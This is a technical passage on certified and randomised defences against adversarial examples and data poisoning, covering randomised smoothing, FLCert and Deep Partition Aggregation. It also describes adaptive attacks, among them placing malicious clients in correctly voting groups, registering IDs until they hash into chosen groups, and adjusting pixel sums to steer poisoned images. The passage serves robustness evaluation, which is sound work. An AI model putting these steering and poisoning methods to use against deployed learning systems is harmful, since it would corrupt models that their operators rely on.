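# Adaptive attacks on certified and randomised defences, and the robustness that remains

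## What a certificate promises and what an adaptive attacker may know

A machine-learning model that does well on ordinary data can fail badly when someone attacks it. One way to attack a model is to change the input it receives after training, usually by a small amount, so that it gives a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial input. NIST (2025), the US standards body, describes how researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier misidentify them. A person would still have recognised the signs.

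The other way to attack a model is to corrupt what it learns from, which is called poisoning. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. A malicious client relabels cars with certain stripes as birds in its own training data, then scales up the update it sends to the server. The shared model then classifies cars with those stripes as birds but treats other inputs much as before, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem.

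Most defences against these attacks are empirical, meaning that their designers test the model against some known attacks and report the accuracy that remains. Better attacks have usually lowered that accuracy later. A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate, that no attack within stated limits can change the model's prediction for a given input. A randomised defence uses randomness to hinder the attacker, for instance by adding noise to the input before classifying it. Some randomised defences have certificates, but many do not.

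The stated limits are the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For images, the usual limit on capabilities is a distance between the original and altered images. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. For poisoning, the limit is more often a count, such as the number of malicious clients. When the limit is a distance, an input's certified radius is the distance up to which its certificate holds.

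### Randomised smoothing, step by step

The best-known defence that is both certified and randomised is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it the form that most later work uses. It wraps an ordinary model, the base classifier, in a vote:

1. Train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A model that has only seen clean images has no particular reason to classify noisy ones correctly.
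2. When an input arrives, make many copies of it and add fresh Gaussian noise of the same σ to each copy.
3. Run every copy through the base classifier and count the labels.
4. Return the most common label if it leads the runner-up by enough to rule out luck. Otherwise abstain, that is, refuse to answer.

Strictly speaking, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under the noise. Nobody can compute the label probabilities exactly for a neural network, so this procedure approximates the smoothed classifier by estimating them from samples.

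Issuing a certificate takes more samples than making a prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on its probability, pA. For the probability of the runner-up, pB, they took the most pessimistic value, 1 − pA. The certified radius in ℓ2 distance is then

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could move a single value by 163 of its 255 steps, or spread a much fainter change over thousands of values. Doubling the radius at the same σ would require pA of about 0.995.

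If the attacker shifts the input by a vector δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. The defender knows only that the base classifier gave the winning label to a share pA of the old cloud. The proof of the formula therefore uses the worst base classifier consistent with that fact, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the shift its share for the winning label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, a shift of length 0.3 leaves the winning label with at least 75% of the votes. The certificate ends at a length of 0.64, where the guaranteed share reaches 50%.

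This argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the theorem holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the network. The bound is also tight, meaning that for any shift longer than r, some base classifier with the same pA and pB would change its smoothed answer. The network under test may well be robust beyond r.

Adding more noise (a larger σ) gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also destroys detail that the base classifier needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained 67% ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.00. Of these two classifiers, only the one with σ = 1.00 could certify anything at a radius of 3.

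Poisoning calls for a different construction, which can be called partition-and-vote. The defender splits the clients, training examples or documents into groups, gets one prediction from each group and returns the most common. In the deterministic version of FLCert, the server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote on every test input. A malicious client can corrupt its own group's model but cannot affect the others. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 malicious clients can therefore corrupt at most 100 of the 500 votes, whatever they do with their data or updates. If the winning label's lead is large enough to survive that many corrupted votes, the prediction is certified. Cao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 81% in this setting on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

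### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies for the stated attack size. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers against adversarial patches, includes both conditions in its formula. A certificate alone guarantees that a label is stable, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it does not guarantee that the label is right.

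What one would really like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every attack in the threat model. For neural networks of any size this is usually out of reach, since exact verification is NP-hard. What a tester can measure is accuracy under attack: the share still classified correctly after a particular attack has done its work. The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

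certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left-hand inequality holds because every correctly classified input with a valid certificate is robust, while some robust inputs may lack a certificate because the proof technique was too crude to find one. The right-hand inequality holds because the threat model allows attacks other than the one that was run, and one of them might succeed where it failed.

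In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) test two MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.1. They attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error and brings it back within the limit if it goes outside. They also tried to certify the networks with two proof methods, one based on linear programming and one based on semidefinite programming, which takes much more compute.

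| | Cheap proof certifies | Expensive proof certifies | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Second network | 82% | 88% | 88% |

For the first network, the true robust accuracy lies between 88% and 90%. Someone with only the faster proof would have had to report a range from 42% to 90%, and might have blamed the network for the proof's weakness. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the model. For the second network, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the robust accuracy is known exactly for that attack size and those inputs. The stronger method took an average of 329 minutes per input to reach this precision.

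Terminology varies in this literature. Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", where most authors would use "empirical" for the result of an attack. The upper and lower bounds also switch when authors write about loss, the training penalty for errors, instead of accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on attacked examples minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. High loss goes with low accuracy, so an attack still gives the optimistic figure and a proof the pessimistic one.

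An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The adaptive drop is accuracy under a non-adaptive attack, such as a standard attack run unchanged, minus accuracy under an adaptive attack of the same size. Residual robustness is the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack allowed. We can know only that it lies between certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack found so far. Suppose a defence has a certified accuracy of 49%, and its accuracy is 80% under a standard attack and 62% under an adaptive one. The adaptive drop is 18 points and residual robustness is between 49% and 62%, so it would be wrong to report 80%, or to report 49% as though an attack had reduced accuracy that far.

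All of this requires that the figures concern the same inputs, the same kind of change and the same denominator, which they do less often than they should. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy and finds the attacked figure higher in every row, by up to 30 percentage points. But the attack has an ℓ∞ limit and the certificate an ℓ2 radius with the same numerical value. With 49 input features, an ℓ∞ limit of ε permits changes of ℓ2 length up to 7ε, seven times the certified radius. The attacked figure also counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while the certified figure counts all inputs. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and calls the comparison a consistency check, and the comparison can support little more than that.

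Reporting accuracy only on certified inputs can hide large differences between methods. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares three methods that predict an angle, counting a prediction as correct if it is within 10 degrees. At a radius of 0.15, the methods were both correct and certified on 95%, 39% and 2% of all test inputs. Among only the inputs that received a certificate, all three were correct close to 100% of the time.

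### When certified accuracy appears to fall

A certificate covers every attack in the threat model, including those not yet invented. A better attack can therefore push accuracy under attack down towards certified accuracy, but it cannot lower certified accuracy if the defender computed it correctly and the certificate's assumptions hold. A reported "drop in certified accuracy" must then have a cause other than a better attack.

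Certified accuracy often falls because the attack size has grown. The best smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These figures are points on one curve, and the decline does not mean that a defence has been broken.

More seriously, an assumption may fail. Several certified defences against poisoning guarantee a prediction as long as the number of poisoned training examples stays below some bound. Cao and colleagues note that in federated learning a single malicious client can poison any number of its own examples, so the bound means little there. They make a related objection to CRFL, an earlier federated defence whose certificate covers only one particular backdoor attack with a limited change to the training data. A single client that does something else falls outside the certificate.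 Cao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but their objection follows from the stated assumptions, not from their experiments. In both cases the theorem remains true but gives no guarantee against an attacker who violates its assumptions.

The code may also fail to do what the theorem requires, for instance because of a faulty random number generator or rounding errors. With smoothing, there is always a small, known chance that sampling error produced a radius that is too large.

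The last possibility is forced abstention, which can occur even when every part of the proof holds. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, an attacker can shift the input by 0.6, just inside its certified radius of 0.64. The winning label keeps its majority, as the certificate promises, but its share of the votes may fall to 53%. A hundred noisy copies are too few to distinguish 53% from an even split, so the practical procedure abstains, even though the ideal smoothed classifier's answer hasn't changed. A tester who reruns certification on the shifted input may find a radius of only 0.04 and record the certificate as lost. But certified accuracy refers to radii around the original inputs, so recomputing it on attacked inputs measures something else.

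Carlini and colleagues hold that attackers, too, must stay within a defence's stated threat model if they are to refute the defence. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with small ℓ∞ changes does not show that the claim was false, though it may be well worth publishing because it indicates that the defence is less useful than people hoped.

### What the attacker may know

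Accuracy under attack depends on how good the attack is, and therefore on what the attacker knows. NIST uses the customary scale, in which white-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know almost nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Adaptive attacks count as white-box. The older *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) divides the attacker's knowledge more finely, into components such as the training set, the features, the learning algorithm and the feedback obtained from queries.

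The useful levels of attacker knowledge are slightly different for certified and randomised defences, because these have parts that an ordinary model lacks. The term "white-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker knows only how the defender draws the noise or also the values drawn. The levels below specify this.

| Attacker's level | Smoothed classifier | Vote over groups of clients |
|---|---|---|
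| Type of defence | Votes over noisy copies | One model per group, then a vote |
| Parameters | σ, number of copies, abstention threshold, base classifier's weights | Number of groups, training algorithm, hash function |
| Actual grouping or random seed | The exact noise vectors | Which client is in which group |
| Issued certificates | The radius for each input | How many malicious clients each prediction withstands |
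| Influence over the grouping or seed | Tampering with the random number generator | Entering a chosen group, or several groups |

The last row concerns what the attacker can do rather than what it knows, and it is the one most likely to invalidate a certificate. FLCert counts one spoiled vote per malicious client, which assumes that every client belongs to exactly one group. A malicious client that got into five groups could spoil five votes. Cao and colleagues chose to group clients by user ID because clients cannot change their IDs after registration.

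The other rows are not in strict order, since a service might publish its certificates and keep the grouping private, or the reverse. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates help an attacker by showing which regions are not worth searching, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. That seems sensible where outsiders can only send queries, but it does little against someone who has the base classifier and knows σ, because that person can run the certification procedure themselves.

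Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in threat models where the attacker cannot access the model's weights. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited value.

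The principle still allows the defender a secret key. Carlini and colleagues require that the key be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Noise that the defender draws afresh for each query meets both requirements. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows the unmodified output can recover the vector by subtraction.

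Randomised smoothing should not depend on keeping a fixed noise seed secret. An attacker who learns the seed knows the finite set of noise vectors and can search for an input that is misclassified under those particular vectors. The statistical guarantee does not cover this attack, because its error rate assumes that the noise is independent of the input.

The grouping of clients is also a poor secret, because replacing it after a leak means regrouping all the clients and retraining all the models. FLCert's certificate holds without secrecy, because it covers any set of malicious clients up to the stated number, including one chosen by an attacker who knows all the groups. Secrecy may still make an actual attack harder, but the defender should not include that in the claimed guarantee.

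### The tester's record

Many disputes about broken certificates are about what somebody originally claimed, so before running any attack, a tester should write down the quantity that the certificate bounds, the assumptions, the confidence level, the treatment of abstentions, and the attacker's knowledge. The record for two of the results above might look like this.

| | Smoothed ImageNet classifier | FLCert on MNIST |
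|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Share of 500 test images correct under any ℓ2 change below 0.5; certified at 49% | Share of test images correct with any 100 of 1,000 clients malicious; certified at 81% |
| Assumptions | Attacker changes only the input; noise is Gaussian, fresh and independent, with σ = 0.25 | Each client belongs to one of 500 groups and cannot move; training is deterministic apart from the attack |
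| Confidence level | At most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image | No sampling error |
| Abstentions | Count as failures | None; ties go to the lowest-numbered class |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything except the noise draws | Everything, including the grouping |

If the confidence entry allows an error rate of 0.1% per image, a run over 500 images can produce half a false certificate on average. One successful attack inside a certified radius could therefore be chance, but five would point to a fault in the code or the assumptions.

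An evaluation needs a rule for counting abstentions under attack as well as in certification. Even without an attacker, the smoothed ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images when it voted with 100 noisy copies, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. If a tester leaves abstentions out of the denominator, the version that abstains more often will have a higher reported accuracy. Counting them as correct because the model "was not fooled" will hide attacks meant to stop it from answering. Whether an abstention is harmless depends on the use. A spam filter can pass a doubtful message to a person, but a car approaching a junction has less time to get help. The tester should therefore decide whether a forced abstention counts as a success for the attacker before seeing how many there are, and should record that decision.

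## Attacking a vote over groups when the grouping is known

FLCert-D, the deterministic version of FLCert, divides clients into groups by hashing their user IDs, and the models from these groups vote. An attacker who knows the hash function and the IDs can therefore work out the grouping. The certificate still holds against this attacker, up to a stated number of malicious clients.

The guarantee depends partly on implementation details that are easy to get wrong. Cao and colleagues fix the random seed for each group's training. Otherwise, retraining a group of entirely honest clients could change its vote, and the proof requires the votes of untouched groups to stay the same. For a similar reason, they break ties by taking the lowest-numbered class instead of choosing at random.

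Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, had already used this construction for ordinary training sets, with training examples in place of clients. They hash an image by summing its pixel values, and assign it to a group by the remainder after dividing that sum by the number of groups. The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a file, deleting the first one would shift all the others and could change every group. Levine and Feizi also sort each group's examples before training, so that their order of arrival makes no difference.

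FLCert-D and Deep Partition Aggregation count an attacker's changes differently. In FLCert-D, a compromised client counts once because it keeps its ID and stays in its group. Deep Partition Aggregation counts insertions and deletions. Altering an example counts twice because it amounts to deleting the old version from one group and inserting the new version, possibly into another. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

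### The vote-margin certificate

Suppose that without an attack, label y wins with n_y votes and label z comes second with n_z. If m clients are malicious, they belong to at most m groups, and all the other groups vote as before. A corrupted group does the most damage by switching its vote from y to z, which shrinks the margin by 2. After the attack, y has at least n_y − m votes and z has at most n_z + m.

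Let t be 1 if z has the lower class number and so wins ties, and 0 if y does. Label y is safe as long as n_y − m ≥ n_z + m + t. The largest m that satisfies this is the certificate:

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 groups, 15 votes for y, 3 for z and 2 for other labels, m* is ⌊12/2⌋ = 6 if y wins ties and ⌊11/2⌋ = 5 if z does.

| Corrupted groups | Votes for y | Votes for z | Winner if y wins ties | Winner if z wins ties |
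|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 | y | y |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | y | y |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | y | z |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | z | z |

The inequality has to hold for every rival label. If two labels tie for second place, one numbered below y and one above, the calculation must use the lower-numbered one. Code that chooses between them arbitrarily can overstate m* by one. Levine and Feizi avoid this by adding the tie term to each rival's votes and taking the maximum over all rivals.

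The server never sees the clean votes, but it can compute m* from the votes it receives. This works because the theorem applies to any two sets of clients that differ in at most m members, and either set can be the clean one. If at most m of the current clients are malicious and m* is at least m, the label is the same as it would be if all of them were honest.

Since m* can't exceed half the number of groups, a defender who wants large certificates needs many groups, and each group's model then trains on less data. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this reduces accuracy. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

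| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one group's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 250 groups, each model learns from about 200 of them, and the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain from more votes. With 1,000 groups, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

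### Choosing clients to fit the groups

An attacker who knows the grouping and wants to change the prediction for one input does best to put one malicious client in each of m groups that vote correctly on it. A second client in the same group adds nothing if the first already controls the group's model. Corrupting a group that votes for the runner-up also adds nothing, and corrupting one that votes for a third label reduces the margin by only 1. In the example above, six clients placed this way are enough if z wins ties, and seven are enough if it doesn't.

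The attacker also has to know how each group votes. An attacker with white-box access can find out by running the models. In federated learning, a client receives its group's current model during training, so an attacker with one client in every group can work out every group's vote.

If the attacker doesn't know the grouping, some clients will land in the same group. Take 100 clients in 20 equal groups, with 10 malicious clients picked at random. A particular group of five escapes all ten with probability

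(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584,

so the attacker reaches 20 × 0.416, or about 8.3 groups on average instead of 10. Some of these will be groups that already vote for the runner-up. In the 15-to-3 example, an attacker placing clients at random would need nine of them to close the margin of 12 on average, compared with six when the placement is deliberate.

Keeping the grouping secret does not strengthen the certificate, but it gives some extra robustness beyond the certified level. This extra margin shrinks when there are many more groups than malicious clients. If a server hashes 1,000 clients into 500 groups, 100 malicious clients chosen without knowing the grouping will still reach about 91 different groups on average. Secrecy then mainly stops the attacker from avoiding groups whose votes are useless to them.

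An attacker who can register new clients may recover even that. They register many IDs, compute the hash of each, and use only those that land in suitable groups. With 20 groups, 15 of which vote correctly, it takes about ten registrations on average to get six IDs into six different correct groups. Fixing user IDs doesn't stop an attacker from registering again, and Cao and colleagues themselves mention an attacker who simulates many fake smartphones on one powerful computer.

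This attack doesn't break the certificate as long as at most m* malicious IDs take part, since the proof covers all placements. But m is the number of malicious accounts, so if accounts are free, a limit of 100 malicious clients is a weak guide to how many people or how much money an attack would take. Restricting registration protects the certificate's assumption that the number of malicious IDs stays within m*. Hashing the IDs with a secret key stops the attacker from working out in advance where a new ID will go, but this protects only the robustness beyond the certificate.

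Steering is even easier in Deep Partition Aggregation, because the attacker writes the examples. Changing the brightness of an MNIST image by a step or two per pixel, out of 255, can give its pixel sum any remainder on division by 1,200, which puts the image in any of the 1,200 groups. Levine and Feizi's certificate also holds against this attack, but a tester who inserts poisoned images without adjusting their pixel sums is running a weaker attack than the threat model allows.

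### Groups drawn at random

FLCert-P, the probabilistic version, draws each group as a random sample of k clients from all n, so the groups may overlap. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k clients from n. If m clients are malicious, the share of all possible groups that contain at least one of them is 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k). Let p_y and p_z be the shares of all possible groups that vote for y and z. In the worst case every affected group switches from y to z, so the prediction is safe if

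p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·C(n−m, k)/C(n, k).

For 1,000 clients, groups of two and 100 malicious clients, the right-hand side is 0.38. For the same protection, FLCert-D with 500 groups needs a lead of 200 votes, or 0.40 of the total. Random groups need a slightly smaller lead because two malicious clients sometimes fall into the same group. In a similar comparison by Levine and Feizi, with 200 flipped labels among 60,000 and 50 labels per group, at most 15.4% of the models are affected with random groups and 16.7% with disjoint ones.

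There are usually too many possible groups to train a model on each one, since 100 clients can form 1.73 × 10¹³ groups of ten. Cao and colleagues therefore train models on N randomly drawn groups. They use the votes to compute a lower confidence bound on p_y and take 1 minus that bound as the upper bound on p_z. They allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had established this kind of guarantee for bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training examples.

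The proof does not cover an attacker who picks clients after seeing which groups the server drew, even though the theorem is stated for every set of m malicious clients. In the proof, the vote after the attack is a probability over a group drawn uniformly from all possible groups. Every set of m clients affects the same share of these groups, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. The deployed system takes a vote among N particular groups, where some clients matter much more than others.

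With 1,000 clients and 500 random groups of two, the average client belongs to one group, but about 370 clients will belong to none and about 80 to three or more. An attacker who compromises the 100 clients with the most memberships will reach roughly 260 of the 500 groups, and more if they avoid overlaps. The inequality allows for only 19% of groups, or 95. Controlling more than half of the models, the attacker could overturn every prediction, including those with a certificate for 100 malicious clients. So FLCert-P's theorems apply to the ideal vote over all possible groups and do not protect the deployed vote from this attacker.

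Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, computed guarantees for randomly drawn groups that the attacker knows. No such guarantee can hold once the attacker can change enough training examples to affect more than half of the groups. On CIFAR-10 with 50 random groups of 1,000 examples, certified accuracy was zero at five changes, a budget equal to 10% of the number of groups. Each example belongs to one group on average, but about 30 of the 50,000 examples will belong to six or more, and five of those can cover a majority. With a hash in place of the random draw, certified accuracy at the same budget was at least 58.6%.

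FLCert-P can withstand an attacker who has seen the groups if the server trains a model on every possible group, which is feasible when there are few clients. One of the datasets Cao and colleagues use has 30 clients, people whose smartphones recorded their movements. With 15 random groups, FLCert-P could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client, because 15 votes are too few to estimate p_y well. With 500 random groups of two, it could certify some predictions against up to eight. But 30 clients can form only 435 pairs. Training a model on every pair would have taken less computation than training on 500 random ones. It would also have removed the sampling error from the certificate and left no random choice of groups for the attacker to exploit.

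Otherwise the server has to draw the groups independently of the attacker's choice of clients and keep them secret until training ends. FLCert-P's certificate holds only if the groups are secret, while secrecy does not strengthen FLCert-D's certificate. Even when the server does both, the sampled vote can differ from the ideal vote by chance if an attack has left the ideal vote with a small margin.

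### FLCert's accuracy under attack

FLCert-D has a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, when the training data is spread evenly over the clients. When Cao and colleagues gave clients different mixtures of digits, as real users would have, it fell to 74%. A single model trained by federated averaging, where the server averages the clients' updates, has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client, because that client can set the average to any value.

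The certificate extends to backdoors, in which the attacker also adds a trigger pattern to the test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this holds only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. When Cao and colleagues certified inputs that already carried the trigger, certified accuracy was similar to that on ordinary inputs, because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's vote.

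They also ran real attacks on the MNIST version with uneven data, using 200 groups and five rules for combining client updates. They used published attacks on these rules to reduce overall accuracy, and a standard image trigger to plant backdoors. With few or no malicious clients, a single model did about as well as FLCert or better. As the number of malicious clients grew, FLCert did better under every rule except FLTrust, where both held up well. FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset of its own.

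These tests set only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. The published attacks on the combination rules target a single shared model and do not spread malicious clients over the groups that vote correctly. The attack on federated averaging forces the combined update to zero, so a corrupted group's model learns nothing. This removes a correct vote, but the untrained model may not vote for the runner-up, in which case the margin falls by 1 rather than the 2 possible with a better attack. An adaptive attack would place one malicious client per group and train each corrupted model towards the runner-up for every targeted input.

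### One attack on a whole test set

The certified accuracies so far come from checking each test input separately. Levine and Feizi state that they let the attacker spend the full budget anew on each one. This is the right assumption if the attacker cares about one particular input, such as a road sign or a person's face. But an attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy has to poison the training data once for all test inputs, because the same corrupted groups vote on every one.

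Suppose there are five groups, two labels and three test inputs. Groups 1, 2 and 3 vote correctly on input A, groups 3, 4 and 5 on input B, and groups 1, 4 and 5 on input C. Each input wins by 3 votes to 2, so m* is 0 for all of them and certified accuracy with one malicious client is 0. The table shows what one malicious client can really do.

| Corrupted group | Input A | Input B | Input C | Still correct |
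|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 3 |

Corrupting one group can flip at most two of the three inputs, so accuracy on this test set is at least one third under any attack by one client. The input-by-input lower bound of 0 is valid but loose. With two malicious clients, both bounds are 0, because corrupting groups 1 and 3 flips all three inputs.

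The general calculation is a search over sets S of at most m groups. For each S and each test input, the winning label loses the votes it had from groups in S, and a rival gains the vote of every group in S that had not already voted for that rival. The input is lost if some rival then wins, with ties broken in the usual way. The certified accuracy of the whole test set is the share of inputs that the vote got right and that are not lost under the worst S. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) defines certified accuracy over a test set in a similar way for a related defence, as a minimum over one shared choice of poisoned partitions.

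Chen and colleagues write this search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each group is either corrupted (1) or not (0). The problem is NP-hard, so they also split the test set into batches, find the worst attack on each batch and add up the losses. This lets the attacker choose new groups for every batch, so the result is still a lower bound on accuracy. With one input per batch, it is the same as the input-by-input certificate. Larger batches give a tighter bound but take much longer to solve.

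The gain on real data is much smaller than in the example. For CIFAR-10 with 50 hashed groups and a budget of 10% of the groups, certified accuracy was 58.6% when inputs were certified one at a time and 61.5% when they were certified in batches. With a budget of 25%, batching raised it from 38.8% to 43.4%. Solving for all 10,000 inputs at once gave only 59.9% and 40.1% at these budgets, because the solver ran out of time and returned a looser bound. Chen and colleagues explain that the gain tends to shrink as the budget grows because there are then so many possible attacks that one of them will probably break most of the vulnerable predictions together.

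A solver that stops early returns the damage done by the best attack it has found and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Only the upper limit supports a certificate, but the best attack found gives a tester the groups to corrupt first. If training malicious clients in those groups causes much less damage than the solver predicted, the difference comes from how hard it is to control a group's vote.

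### Counting the changes each group needs

The vote-margin certificate assumes that a single poisoned item in a group lets the attacker control that group's vote. For flipped labels this is often far too pessimistic, because a model trained on thousands of examples may not change its answer when one label is wrong. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate, for each group and each label, the smallest number of flips that makes the group's model vote for that label. They then look for the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest flips in total.

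In the 15-to-3 example, suppose that z wins ties and that changing any group's vote takes four flips. The attacker must still switch six groups to close the margin of 12, which now takes 24 flips, so the certificate is 23 flips instead of 5. When some groups take more flips to switch than others, an attacker who knows the grouping should target the correctly voting groups that take the fewest.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify what looks like a hard integer program for finding the smallest successful attack. For each rival label, they find the smallest attack that puts it ahead of the original winner, ignoring whether a third label ends up ahead of both. This doesn't change the minimum over all rivals, because a third label in the lead would also overturn the prediction. Each rival then gives a version of the knapsack problem, solvable in time that grows with the square of the number of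 groups.

The harder part is finding how many label flips it takes to change a single group's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that certain neural networks of infinite width make the same predictions as kernel methods, which classify an input by a weighted sum over the training labels. With two classes, labels of +1 and −1 and a suitable training setting, the weights depend only on how similar each training example is to the test input, so flipping labels does not change them. The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, in order, until the sum changes sign, and the number of flips this takes is the exact minimum. With more than two classes, the number of flips needed to reach a particular label is NP-hard to compute exactly, but upper and lower bounds on the resulting certificates were nearly equal in the experiments.

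On CIFAR-10 with only 10 groups, one version of this method certified a median of 219 label flips, while the ordinary vote margin can never certify more than 5. With 1,000 groups the median fell to 173. As groups get smaller, one flip becomes enough to change a group's vote, and the new certificate converges to the ordinary one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all the data, which kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. They conclude that splitting the data into very many groups may waste robustness that the underlying models have.

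However, the comparison between 219 and 173 is between ensembles of the same kind of model. Levine and Feizi had certified a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, using a label-flip variant of their method and the same pretrained image features. Their median is over all test images, while that of Mohgaonkar and colleagues is over correctly classified images only, which is more generous. The new calculation therefore shows how loose the vote bound can be for a given ensemble, but its median of 219 is still below the older one. For the most robust images, the single undivided model is certified against more flips, since Levine and Feizi could not certify any image beyond 500.

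It also applies only to flipped labels and assumes that the images are clean. The results are exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for the finite networks used in practice. A malicious client in FLCert is a much stronger attacker than someone who flips labels, because it can send the server any update. Under federated averaging, one client can take over its group's model, so an attacker needs only one client per group and the vote margin has no slack of this kind. More robust ways of combining updates might raise that number, but Cao and colleagues point out that the existing proofs for them only limit how far the model's parameters can move and don't guarantee which labels it predicts.

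## Groupings that the attacker can influence

The vote-margin certificate allows for one corrupted vote per malicious participant (a client, training example or document). This is correct only if the grouping is stable, meaning that one participant can alter the contents of at most a fixed number of groups, c. Then m malicious participants can change at most cm votes, and a prediction is safe if its margin is at least twice that number. FLCert-D has c = 1, and so does Deep Partition Aggregation, as long as an altered example counts as two changes. With 20 groups, the margin cannot exceed 20, so a grouping with c = 5 could certify a prediction against at most two malicious participants, and one with c above 10 could not certify it against any.

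Hashing meets the condition because it assigns each client or example to a group without using any information about the others, so the attacker cannot change the groups of the honest ones.

Whether a grouping is stable can also depend on the threat model. In their label-flip variant, Levine and Feizi sort all the training images by pixel values and assign them to the groups in rotation, which makes the groups more equal in size than hashing does. As with grouping by position in a file, one extra image would move all the later ones to different groups. The certificate still holds because the attacker in this variant can change labels but cannot add, remove or alter images.

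### Grouping clients by their updates

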